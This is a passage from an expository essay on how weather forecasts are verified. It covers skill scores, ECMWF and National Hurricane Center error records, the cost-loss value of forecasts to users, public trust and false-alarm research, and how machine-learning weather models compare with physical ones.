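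At sea level, human forecasters stayed ahead of the computer for much longer. Hirano measures skill there against the average human score up to mid-1966. From 1966 to 1975, forecasters who could consult the computer's output had a skill of about 16%, compared with about 9% for the model alone. Part of that lead may have come from fresher information, because the human forecasts were for 30 hours ahead and the computer's were for 36. In January 1978 the Americans gave the model a finer grid, and its skill rose from 13% to 20%, just above the best year in the human record (19%, in 1971). By then the two could not be compared directly, because the official series had switched from human to computer forecasts in 1975.

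Scores can also improve because the weather becomes easier to forecast. Hirano's figures allow a check on this because the Americans kept a second model running for more than a decade after its last major change in 1981. Its sea-level S1 score improved only from 48.4 in 1981 to 47.1 in 1993, while the main model's improved from 49.6 to 34.4. Easier weather would have helped both models, so most of the main model's gain must have come from improvements to the model and the way it used its data.

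Rain forecasts did not always improve along with pressure forecasts. Shuman reports that the skill of 36-hour forecasts of the 500 hPa pattern rose from about 30% to about 60% in twenty years. Forecasts of how much rain would fall improved sharply around 1960 but very little over the next fifteen years. Anyone who saw only the pressure scores would have thought the public was getting better forecasts than it was.

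### A day gained per decade

Meteorologists now usually score the same pattern with the anomaly correlation. They map the height at which the pressure falls to 500 hPa, which is greater over warm air than over cold, and whose contours the winds roughly follow. The verifier subtracts the normal height for the place and season from both the forecast and the observed height, which leaves two anomalies, f and a, at each point. The score is the correlation between them:

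anomaly correlation = sum of (f × a) / √(sum of f² × sum of a²)

Without the subtraction, even climatology would score well, because the height is always greater in the tropics than near the poles.

Services publish the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error, as well as the anomaly correlation, because the correlation measures whether a forecast puts the highs and lows in the right places but not whether it makes them too strong. For example, if the observed anomalies at four places are +120, +40, −60 and −100 metres and the forecast anomalies are +90, +80, −100 and −40, the correlation is 0.86. Doubling every forecast anomaly would leave the correlation at 0.86 but raise the root-mean-square error from 44 to 97 metres.

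ECMWF converts the correlation into days. Its yearly review, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025), plots how many days ahead the correlation stays above 80%, for every month since 1981. If that limit moves from five days to six over ten years, a six-day forecast is as good as a five-day one was a decade earlier. The Met Office's gain of three days in 30 years is the same pace, one day per decade.

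The phrase describes a long-run average, and individual years can differ from it. Haiden and colleagues see no clear recent improvement in this score, partly because some years are easier to forecast than others and partly because ECMWF's ensemble has improved more than its single forecast.

### A competitor keeps the scores

In 2011 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, made ECMWF its lead centre for verifying single forecasts, as opposed to ensembles. According to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*, a WMO commission specified in detail how to produce a standard set of scores. The forecasting centres exchange their results through ECMWF, which provides the comparisons.

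ECMWF is also one of the competitors, so it could have a reason to favour itself. The common procedures help prevent this, because ECMWF cannot pick a formula that suits its own model. Choosing what to count as the true weather is harder. One standard method scores each centre against its own analysis, which starts from one of its own recent forecasts. If a model runs too warm over an ocean with few instruments, its analysis will probably be too warm there as well, and the error will not show in the score. The centres therefore also exchange scores against weather balloon readings, though balloons leave large gaps over the oceans.

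Scoring forecasts against each centre's own analysis can produce a different winner from scoring them against balloon measurements. For two-day forecasts of tropical winds about 1.5 km up, Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF does not lead under the first method but has the smallest overall error under the second. They explain that smoother analyses and forecasts can get lower errors under the first method. In this case, a standard method puts ECMWF, which runs the comparison, at a disadvantage.

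Outsiders can also repeat some of the verification work. *TIGGE at 20* (Snell, 2026) describes a shared archive that has let researchers compare the global centres' ensemble forecasts for two decades. Haiden and colleagues use the archive, but caution that the other centres' rain forecasts come at a lower resolution, and that differences in how each centre reduced the resolution may affect the result.

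ECMWF can still lead with its best numbers, since it chooses its headline scores together with its member states. The evaluation concentrates on the upper air, where ECMWF is ahead, but ECMWF also states in the opening summary that other centres have partly taken the lead on surface weather, especially in the short range. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that a committee of member states noted the same weakness. Some of those states run rival forecasting centres, so they have good reason to read the figures closely.

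For the physical model, the main results in the 2025 evaluation were:

- Six days ahead, the average error in the 500 hPa height was the lowest yet in both hemispheres. More persistent weather probably helped in the south. In the north the error fell even though the weather had become less persistent.
- ECMWF's lead over other centres' physical models in the northern upper air was about a third of a day, or some three years of progress at a day per decade.
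- The share of ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors had fallen from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. "Large" means a continuous ranked probability score above 5 degrees. This score adds up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold.
- Three days ahead, the average error in the position of tropical cyclones was just under 150 km, also the lowest yet.
- The ensemble's temperature forecasts for about 1.5 km up had become more overconfident than in previous years.

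### Testing an upgrade before it takes over

When a service replaces its model, the existing record applies to the old version, and the new one may be worse calibrated, as Wilks's seasonal outlooks were. Services reduce this risk by running parallel trials, in which both versions forecast the same dates before users have to depend on the new one. Shuman was already planning such trials in 1977. Three candidates to replace one American model would compete on selected cases, and the winner would then undergo extensive tests against the model in use.

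ECMWF summarises its trials in scorecards. The *Scorecard* for an upgrade to its machine-learning model, for example, compares two versions of the model over January to March 2026, at ten lead times in 11 regions, and marks the differences that are significant with 95% confidence. That makes 110 comparisons for each score of each weather variable. If the two versions were equally good, five or six of the 110 would probably be marked by chance, so a consistent pattern is stronger evidence than any single mark.

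ECMWF upgraded its physical model on 12 November 2024. According to Haiden and colleagues, the new ensemble did better in 73% of the comparisons on two important measures. In the northern winter it improved the temperature score by 11% one day ahead and 2% ten days ahead, while results in the tropics were more mixed. ECMWF noticed only after the release that individual runs in the ensemble were producing rather extreme scenarios. Averages over many dates can easily hide a few such runs. ECMWF now expects to tone these scenarios down.

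ECMWF gave users months of notice before the next upgrade. It scheduled a webinar about the upgrade for September 2025, and Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) presented the evaluation in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* the following March. When the upgrade went live in May, ECMWF updated its public lists of known faults, according to its *Blog from May, 2026* (2026). It also recalibrated a statistical correction for rain forecasts because the new version handles showers differently.

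A trial of a few months covers only a small sample of weather. To get a longer record, ECMWF also makes re-forecasts by running the new version of its model from the starting conditions of dates in past years and comparing the results with what happened. Users can then learn the model's usual errors, and which forecasts are extreme compared with what it usually predicts, before it forecasts any new weather. For this to work, the re-forecasts need to resemble live forecasts. According to ECMWF's *Section 2A.1.2.1 Medium Range Ensemble forecasts*, the same new analysis of the ocean and sea ice supplies the starting conditions for both.

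Re-forecasts are weaker evidence than live forecasts in one respect, because the developers already know what the weather was and may have tuned the model to it. Developers routinely tune their models. Before the 2024 upgrade, for example, ECMWF reduced one setting by 16% and another by 15% to balance the evidence from several kinds of verification.

People could try out a delegate for a reservoir in a similar way, by recording what it would do while engineers kept running the dam. This would test only its forecasts, not its decisions.

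### The hurricane centre's errors

The US National Hurricane Center reports on its own errors after every season. The *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* for 2025 (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Every six hours, forecasters predict each storm's position and strongest winds at eight times from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, the centre reviews all the data and draws up a "best track", its final estimate of each storm's position and strength. The track error is the distance between the forecast position and the best-track position. If forecasters issued a special update between regular forecasts, the centre still scores the original forecast.

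The centre then compares these errors with those of simple models that use only the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms. These are the figures for Atlantic forecasts 48 hours ahead, in nautical miles (1.85 km) and knots:

| | 2025 | Average, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Track: official error | 53.4 miles | 58.7 miles |
| Track: simple model's error | 190.6 miles | 203.1 miles |
| Track: skill | 72.0% | 71.1% |
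| Wind: official error | 13.7 knots | 10.0 knots |
| Wind: simple model's error | 23.1 knots | 16.5 knots |
| Wind: skill | 40.7% | 39.4% |

The skill of wind forecasts rose slightly in 2025, even though their errors were 37% above the recent average. The simple model's errors were 40% above their own recent average, because an unusually large share of the forecasts involved storms that strengthened very quickly. Comparison with the simple model adjusts only roughly for how hard the storms were to forecast. From 1990 to 2009, the simple model's errors explained 67% of the yearly variation in official track errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead.

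The centre also has performance targets under a 1993 law on government results. It publicly reported that it missed both of its 48-hour Atlantic targets in 2025, narrowly for track (52 miles) and clearly for wind (10 knots).

A critic could object that the National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts against a best track that it draws itself. The best track is deliberately smoothed and may be 5 to 10 miles from where a strong hurricane was at a given moment. That gap is small compared with a 53-mile error at 48 hours, but it matters more compared with the 20-mile error at 12 hours. Outsiders can examine the results, because the centre offers its individual Atlantic forecast errors since 1970 for download. The Met Office avoids the problem when it scores its own model. According to its *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025*, it takes the storm positions from centres in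 Japan and the United States, and has found that the choice between their real-time positions and their best tracks usually makes little difference.

A less obvious weakness is that a forecast counts only if the storm was still a tropical cyclone at the forecast time. If forecasters predict that a storm will be a hurricane in five days and it dissipates after three, the average leaves out the five-day error. Of the 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, only 64 counted toward the five-day average.

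The centre also uses its record to draw the cone around the expected track on its maps. The cone is made from circles large enough to contain two-thirds of the centre's forecast errors over the past five years. For 2026 it reduced the Atlantic circle at 48 hours from 67 miles to 62. Someone looking at the map can therefore see how large past errors were, even if they have never heard of a best track.

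### Forecasters against the best automated guidance

Scores can also determine how much authority human forecasters keep. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak, Bailey and colleagues compared the forecasts issued by people at an American national centre with the automated forecasts available to them. They scored the heavy-rain forecasts with the threat score, which is Gilbert's measure without his correction for chance.

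In predicting an inch or more of rain in the coming day, the forecasters beat two American models by 20–40% over two decades and ECMWF's single forecast by 5–15%. The model forecasts were several hours older than the human ones, and nobody had corrected the models' systematic errors.

Novak and colleagues then used a harder benchmark, an automated blend of several models that corrected for such errors and was ready about an hour before the forecasters' deadline. In 2012 the human rain forecasts were not significantly better than the blend. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble was significantly better than the forecasters. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, the result depended on the baseline, and a centre that wanted to defend its staff could have compared them only with the American models.

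The researchers concluded that it was premature to claim that human forecasters were superior, and even asked whether their superiority had ended. They did not recommend removing forecasters. The study had tested only accuracy, for two kinds of weather, and the comparison with the best guidance covered only two years. Statistical corrections also work best on errors that recur, and there are few past cases to base them on in unusual weather, when a forecaster's decision may matter most. When forecasters changed an automated temperature by more than 8°F (4.4°C), they improved on it by about 15% on average, compared with about 5% for small changes. These improvements were over an older kind of guidance, so they do not show that forecasters could correct the best guidance when it was badly wrong.

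By then the centre was already telling forecasters to start from the most skilful automated forecast and change it only when they were confident. This makes sense on the evidence, but Novak and colleagues, citing the meteorologist Lance Bosart, warn that forecasters who seldom intervene may lose the ability to recognise when they should.

Hurricane forecasters have a stronger case for keeping the final say. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, the forecasters' Atlantic track predictions from 2023 to 2025 were about as skilful as the best blends of models, although in 2025 a machine-learning model was slightly more skilful up to three days ahead. When storms were strengthening rapidly, or were forecast to, the official wind forecasts had smaller errors than the models at almost every lead time.

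## Why people act on forecasts they cannot follow

Verification scores such as anomaly correlation help a weather service choose between models, but they don't help a market trader decide whether to hire a cover for tomorrow's stall. She has to weigh the price of the cover against the value of the stock that rain would ruin, and the only number she needs from the forecaster is the probability of rain.

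### What a user needs from a forecast

The usual way to analyse her choice is the cost-loss model. The cover costs her an amount C whatever the weather. Doing without it costs nothing on a dry day and a larger amount L on a wet one. If the chance of rain is p, doing without the cover costs her p × L on average. She should hire it when p × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C / L

Suppose the cover costs 20 and ruined stock costs 100, so her threshold is 20%. The 100 forecasts in the Brier score example gave a 10% chance of rain on 50 days, 40% on 30 days and 80% on 20 days, and it rained on 5, 15 and 16 of those days respectively. If she follows the forecasts, she hires the cover on the 50 days with a forecast of 40% or 80%, and loses her stock on five of the other 50.

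| What she does | Days with cover | Cost of cover | Wet days without cover | Lost stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the forecasts | 50 | 1,000 | 5 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Always hires the cover | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Never hires it | 0 | 0 | 36 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Knows the weather in advance | 36 | 720 | 0 | 0 | 720 |

Without a forecast, she would do best to hire the cover every day, because it rains on 36% of days. Compared with doing that, the forecasts save her 500, which is 39% of the 1,280 that perfect forecasts would save.

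Other traders would save different amounts with exactly the same forecasts:

| Cost of cover | Total if she follows the forecasts | Total with the cheaper fixed habit | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 500 (always) | 0 |
| 20 | 1,500 | 2,000 (always) | 500 |
| 36 | 2,300 | 3,600 (always or never) | 1,300 |
| 60 | 3,200 | 3,600 (never) | 400 |
| 90 | 3,600 | 3,600 (never) | 0 |

A trader whose cover costs 5 should hire it whenever the chance of rain is above 5%. Every forecast is above that, so she hires it every day, as she would have done without the forecasts. A trader whose cover costs 90 never hires it. The forecasts are worth most to a trader whose cover costs 36, because without them she would have no reason to prefer always hiring cover to never hiring it. So a person who ignores the forecast and a person who plans every day around it may both be acting sensibly.

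If the forecasts are calibrated, a trader who follows them pays no more in the long run than if she always hired the cover or never did, because on days with the same forecast she pays C or an average of p × L, whichever is less. Poor calibration removes this protection for some users. In the example, it rained on half of the 30 days with a 40% forecast. A trader whose cover costs 45 would have gone without it on all 30 days and lost 1,500 in stock, when covers would have cost her 1,350. The error cost nothing to traders whose cover cost less than 40 or more than 50.

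Calibration makes a forecast probability safe to act on, but the savings come from resolution. If the forecast were 36% every day, a trader who hires cover whenever the probability exceeds 20% would still hire it every day.

The trader does not need the forecaster's reasons. An explanation might reassure her, but it would not change a figure in either table unless it included something about tomorrow that the forecaster had overlooked. She needs some reason to think that rain follows about 40% of the 40% forecasts, and she needs to know her own costs. Most people know at least roughly what is at stake for them. The people who told Gigerenzer and colleagues that they would take an umbrella at a 51% to 56% chance of rain were in effect saying that carrying one is a little more than half as unpleasant as getting wet.

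The model assumes that the cover prevents the whole loss and that the trader cares only about her average bill. If one soaked delivery would bankrupt her, she should hire the cover at a lower probability of rain. Either way, she sets the threshold herself. An AI system that hired covers for her would need information about her costs and fears as well as the weather.

### What people know about false alarms

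If people rely on forecasts because of published verification, they should know at least roughly how often the forecasts are right. American tornado warnings provide a test, because the National Weather Service counts its false alarms. About three-quarters of warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, note that the Service reports this rate but does not actively tell the public about it, and that nobody announces afterwards that a warning was a false alarm. They interviewed 804 people by telephone after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, within a month of each event. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were, but people in counties with higher rates were less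 likely to protect themselves.

The people interviewed also disagreed about what "false alarm" meant. About 41% described it as a prediction that did not come true, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35% described it as a warning issued without good cause, and some of them thought that forecasters had lied. The sample was not very representative, because only 11% of the households responded and 31% of those interviewed were over 65, compared with about 13% of the counties' residents.

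Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in 12 south-eastern states and found an even wider gap between perceived and actual false alarm rates. On average, respondents thought that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms. The actual rate in their counties averaged about 87%, and the two rates were almost uncorrelated (0.01). About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning over five years had been a false alarm.

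Unlike Trainor and colleagues, Lim and colleagues found no link between a county's actual false alarm rate and whether people acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act, although another survey they cite, by Jauernic and van den Broeke, found the opposite. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. But people are not always good at predicting their own behaviour. The county rates are also noisy, because the average county had only about 13 warnings in five years. One more tornado would have changed its rate by about eight percentage points, and noise that large could hide a weak effect.

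Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, counted deaths and injuries in American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 instead of relying on self-reports. Hardly anyone can estimate the false alarm rate in their area, but Simmons and Sutter found that a rise of one standard deviation in that rate increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, other things being equal.

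Perhaps people respond to false alarms without keeping count. Someone who has gone down to the basement six times for nothing may be slower the seventh time, and still have no idea what percentage of warnings come true. This would explain why Trainor and colleagues found an effect on behaviour but not on belief. Or tornadoes may be harder to detect in some places, so that forecasters there raise more false alarms and residents have more trouble seeing the danger. Simmons and Sutter allowed for the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning, but they could not observe whether people took shelter.

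People seem to have some sense of how accurate past warnings have been. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) compared a large regional survey with the National Weather Service's archive of warnings and tornadoes. People's views of how accurate the warnings were depended partly on the local record and partly on their own knowledge and background. Those who thought the warnings accurate trusted the Service more, and those who trusted it more were more likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. These links are correlations, and the last one concerns only what people said they would do.

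An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving icy roads untreated brought a large penalty. Each person saw a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid, and the researchers varied how often the advice to salt was a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, there were 354 participants and the cry-wolf effect was moderate. Very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing made people more willing to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

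Joslyn and LeClerc found something similar in three earlier experiments, published in 2012, that used the same kind of task. People who saw a statement of the uncertainty made better decisions than those who saw only a temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. Larger forecast errors made people reluctant to act, but less so if they had seen the uncertainty.

Under the cost-loss model, the probability may have helped because it let people apply their own thresholds, whereas a plain instruction to salt the roads applies one threshold to everybody. A probability also changes what counts as a mistake, since a mild night after a forecast of a 30% chance of ice is no reason to think worse of the forecaster. But participants in a laboratory lose only points or a little money, and they learn the result of each decision at once, so the experiments are better evidence about road managers than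 about families facing a tornado.

People can benefit from a probability even if they misread it, as the similar umbrella thresholds in the survey by Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest. Forecasters' responses to such confusion may be more harmful. In *Probability Forecasts* (1974), Murphy and Winkler reported that about half of the National Weather Service forecasters who answered their survey were affected by their impressions of how the public interpreted rain probabilities. Some moved their forecasts towards a plain yes or no, and others towards the climatological frequency. Either change takes away the calibration the trader needs, even if the forecaster means to help her.

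### Confidence in AI forecasts

In 2026 the Met Office published a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults about forecasts from physical models and forecasts that AI might produce in future. *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that the survey asked how confident people would be in using each kind for everyday and high-stakes decisions, and how accurate they thought each would be for daily and severe weather. A second Met Office article, *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, also reports how many people did not know.

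| | Physics-based forecasts | AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Would be confident making decisions with them | about 80% | about 40% |
| Think they are, or would be, accurate | about 78% | about 45% |
| Don't know how accurate | under 1% | about 20% |

TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* reports higher confidence, 87.7% for physics-based forecasts and 49.4% for AI ones, but the gap is nearly the same size. In it, 30% were "very confident" in physics-based forecasts and 11% in AI ones.

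A difference in understanding is unlikely to explain the gap, because few respondents could have described how a physical model works either. Yet almost all of them had an opinion about its accuracy. They were probably thinking of the forecasts they already used.

Edward Pope, the survey's lead author, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism" because people have had little direct evidence of what AI forecasts can do. The "don't know" answers partly support this explanation. Excluding them, about 56% of respondents expected AI forecasts to be accurate and 79% thought physics-based ones were, so the gap shrinks from 33 percentage points to about 23. Uncertainty about something new therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap, and the rest comes from people who had a view and had less confidence in AI forecasts.

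Direct evidence was available in published scores, including the 2025 hurricane results, in which a machine-learning model did slightly better than the official forecasts. Most respondents either had not seen such results or were not persuaded by them. This is only modest evidence against the idea that published verification produces public confidence, because the question was about forecasts that the Met Office did not yet issue, and British respondents might reasonably have wanted to see how well AI predicted British weather.

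People's opinions of a method may also be a poor guide to whether they rely on it. YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) asked 1,100 American adults whether human meteorologists or algorithms forecast the weather more reliably. Of these, 28% chose human meteorologists, 5% chose algorithms, 45% thought them equally accurate and 22% were not sure. But 65% of the same sample used weather apps, many of which are largely or wholly automated, and 91% of those users thought their app at least somewhat accurate. People who doubt algorithms in general can be quite satisfied with the one on their phone. If so, confidence in AI forecasts may rise once people have used them for a while, perhaps without their noticing.

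### Where the confidence comes from

Most people think that forecasts are accurate, though few seem to know the scores. Their confidence most likely comes from personal experience. In the YouGov poll, 56% of Americans checked the forecast at least once a day, so they have many chances to see whether it was right.

In *Quantifying how user-interaction can modify the perception of the value of climate information*, Pope, Buontempo and Economou (2017) modelled users who hold a belief about how accurate a service is and revise it after each outcome. They concluded that a typical user may need 30 or more forecasts to tell what the service is worth.

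A calculation with invented numbers shows why a user needs many forecasts to judge a service's accuracy. Suppose a user thinks a service is right either 80% or 60% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 0.8/0.6, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.2/0.4. After ten forecasts, eight of them correct, the odds are about 2.5 to 1, so the probability that the service is right 80% of the time is 71%. After 30 forecasts, 24 of them correct, that probability is 94%.

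Someone who checks tomorrow's forecast every day can compare 30 forecasts with the weather in a month. Seasonal outlooks, at one per season, would take more than seven years to provide as many comparisons, and the average resident in the survey by Lim and colleagues would need about 12 years to receive 30 tornado warnings. Experience is therefore a plausible reason to rely on daily forecasts, but a weak one to rely on warnings of rare events. People can learn from a month or two of experience that a forecast is usually about right, but they can't check its calibration closely enough to learn that its 40% forecasts should have been 50%.

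People also don't judge their experience neutrally. Among app users in the YouGov poll, 44% of Democrats called their app very accurate, compared with 33% of Republicans and 22% of independents. Each group had only about 200 to 270 people, but the difference between Democrats and independents is too large to attribute to chance. It seems unlikely that independents get such worse forecasts. Vaughn and colleagues found that people who thought forecasts were more consistent also tended to trust weather apps more. Consistency is not the same as accuracy, because a good forecaster should change the forecast when new observations arrive.

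Familiar presenters may matter more when the weather is dangerous. According to Penn State's course material *Forecasts, Forecasts Everywhere*, a 2017 survey found that about 65% of people learned of tornado warnings mainly from television. Presenters can also supply details that an app leaves out. The course describes a day when an app in Pennsylvania showed only a rain cloud, while television forecasters could explain that the rain would stop after the morning. In another of its examples, decision makers for the Miami Marlins baseball team relied on mobile apps, left the stadium's retractable roof open, and had to stop play for rain.

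The evidence that presenters create confidence is weaker. In interviews by Trainor and colleagues, people who trusted their local weather providers perceived slightly fewer false alarms (correlation −0.17). The researchers note that the influence could also run the other way, since people who notice fewer false alarms have more reason to trust the provider. Presenters hardly seem necessary for confidence in everyday forecasts. In the YouGov poll, 93% of those who got forecasts from television thought them at least somewhat accurate, compared with 91% for apps.

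Public institutions also start with a lot of goodwill. In the Met Office's tracking survey of May 2025, 84% of the public said they trusted it, and 67% chose it as the most trusted of the providers they knew. After its red warning for extreme heat in June 2026, the Met Office found that 96% of people in the area knew about the warning and 97% of those people took action. An organization's surveys about itself call for some caution, but YouGov also found high trust in the United States, where 69% of adults called the National Weather Service trustworthy and only 3% untrustworthy.

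It is hard to tell how much of this goodwill comes from the institution and how much from decades of useful forecasts. Most Americans get their everyday forecasts from private companies, according to Penn State, and many may not know how much those companies depend on public data. Politicians and journalists can demand an explanation from an institution when it fails, but not from an anonymous app. None of these polls tested whether people trusted the institution for that reason. If the people who doubted AI forecasts assumed that the Met Office would issue them, its reputation was not enough to remove their doubts.

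Experts read the verification scores and use them to choose and improve the models. A trader gets a better forecast because of this work, even if she has never heard of a Brier score. Verification would then explain her reliance indirectly, because it improves the forecasts and she keeps using them after noticing that they are usually right.

This account fits the evidence better than the idea that the public responds to published records, and it allows for the influence of experience, presenters and institutions. It is the hardest of the four explanations to test because every large weather service verifies its forecasts, so researchers have no comparable country where people use unverified ones. It also has a gap for rare events, because residents see too few warnings to notice whether the experts have done their job and must take the warnings' quality largely on trust.

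None of the surveys and experiments on warnings, apps and AI forecasts directly tested whether people rely on forecasts more after seeing a verification record. The Met Office plans to repeat its survey and could test this fairly easily by showing half of the respondents how AI and physics-based forecasts had scored on the same days, then asking all of them which they would use.

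## Machine-learning weather models as a test case

A machine-learning weather model contains no equations for wind or heat, only millions of numbers that a computer adjusted until the forecasts matched past weather, so nobody can trace a number in its forecast to the rule that should have produced it, as developers can with a physical model. Weather services still began using these models about three years after the first competitive ones appeared. Meteorologists are probably the clearest case of professionals accepting a track record in place of understanding.

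### How a computer learns to step the weather forward

The training data usually come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past global weather. To make one, a weather service feeds old observations into a modern data assimilation system, which fills the gaps with short forecasts from a physical model. Pinnington (2026), an ECMWF scientist, describes the centre's reanalysis, ERA5, as over 50 years of blended observations and physics. Most machine-learning models train on about 40 years of it.

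Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write such a model as a single function:

weather at time t + Δt = network(weather at time t)

The step Δt is often between 6 and 24 hours. During training, the computer might take the reanalysis for noon on some day in 1994, calculate a forecast for six o'clock that evening and compare it with the reanalysis for that time. It then changes each number in the network slightly, in the direction that would have reduced the error, and moves on to another date. After training, the numbers stay fixed. To forecast further ahead, the model takes its own output as its next input, so 60 six-hour steps make a 15-day forecast.

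The error measure used in training affects what a model learns to forecast. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 20 or 60 knots to a harbour. A forecast of 40 has a squared error of 400 either way, while a forecast of 60 has a squared error of 0 or 1,600, which averages 800. A model that minimizes squared error will therefore learn to forecast 40, even though the wind will not be 40 knots. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* explains that this kind of smoothing generally improves global scores and storm track forecasts but makes extremes too weak. Newer models reduce the problem by producing an ensemble of different outcomes instead of one average.

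Developers know the training data, the network's architecture and the score it was trained to minimize, but they don't know what the trained weights mean in meteorological terms. Hassanzadeh and colleagues say that the sources of the models' accuracy are poorly understood. They cite an older estimate that skilful forecasting from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of data, but the models achieved it with forty.

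### ECMWF's model beside its physical one

A timeline from EU Space (2026) dates the first competitive models to February 2022 and ECMWF's first live experimental forecasts to October 2023. ECMWF made its single machine-learning forecast operational on 25 February 2025, so users could watch it for 16 months before it became official. The ensemble followed on 1 July 2025, and the second version of both went live on 12 May 2026, as ECMWF (2026) announced.

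*AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that the machine-learning model produces forecasts ten times faster than the physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Its grid is coarser, with points about 30 km apart on 13 levels, compared with 9 km and 137 levels for the physical model.

These are the main comparisons with the physical model. The first four rows come from Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, the fifth from ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) and the last from Kocsis and Baran.

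| What the forecast covers | Machine-learning model against physical model |
|---|---|
| Most upper-air and surface weather, medium range | Errors typically 5–15% lower |
| Rain, medium range | About 10% better, worth half a day to a day |
| Position of tropical cyclones | Errors substantially smaller |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | Errors generally larger, because storms are too weak |
| Wave height (second version) | Errors about 10% lower |
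| Wind near the ground at 9,246 stations, uncorrected | Clearly worse at every lead time |

The row on wind conflicts with another of ECMWF's findings. Haiden and Chevallier report that the member states' technical committee judged the machine-learning model better on wind speed, especially over Europe and in flatter country. Kocsis and Baran used stations around the world from July to November 2025 and took the forecast from the nearest grid point. Grid points are 30 km apart, so the nearest one to a coastal station could easily be in the sea, and the nearest one to a valley station could be on a hillside. That would explain at least part of the disagreement. A statistical correction based on recent errors removed much of the gap, and the rest was mostly significant only at short lead times.

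The same committee noted that the skill of ECMWF's model, like that of several other machine-learning models, had fallen slightly over the previous 12 months. It also welcomed the information ECMWF had given users on verification and on how the model behaves, to help them build trust, which suggests that even the official customers wanted more than scores.

### The hurricane seasons of 2025 and 2026

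Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, trained a model on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) summarizes the results, which the laboratory published in *Nature* that August. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind extent were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its three-day position error was around 100 km, about the same as the US National Hurricane Center's official two-day error in the Atlantic in 2025, though for a different set of storms.

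Forecasters had assumed that predicting a hurricane's strength required a very fine grid, because so much happens near the storm's core. The DeepMind model can predict it with grid points 28 km apart. The company says that this surprised scientists and that they cannot yet fully explain it.

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the hurricane centre began using the model in its official forecasts in 2025, the model's first live season, although new models usually take years to refine after their introduction. Google DeepMind says that the model helped the centre predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica.

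In 2025 a machine-learning model narrowly beat the official track forecasts at shorter range, and in 2026 the official forecasts fell further behind. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones. Its wind speed forecasts were roughly as accurate as the official ones, and a blend of models that corrects for their recent biases did best on wind speed.

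In October, Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida panhandle. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, describes an analysis by the company HurriLab in which the European and American physical ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. DeepMind's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours, three days ahead. The European and American machine-learning ensembles also predicted the track much more accurately than their physical counterparts.

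Several things complicate the comparison with human forecasters. The official forecasts already draw on DeepMind's model, so the two are not independent. The centre also deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours makes evacuations hard to plan. For Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, DeepMind had by far the smallest track errors, but at first its track shifted far more between forecasts than the official one did. The first Atlantic hurricane of 2026 did not form until October, so the September figures probably rest mostly on Pacific storms.

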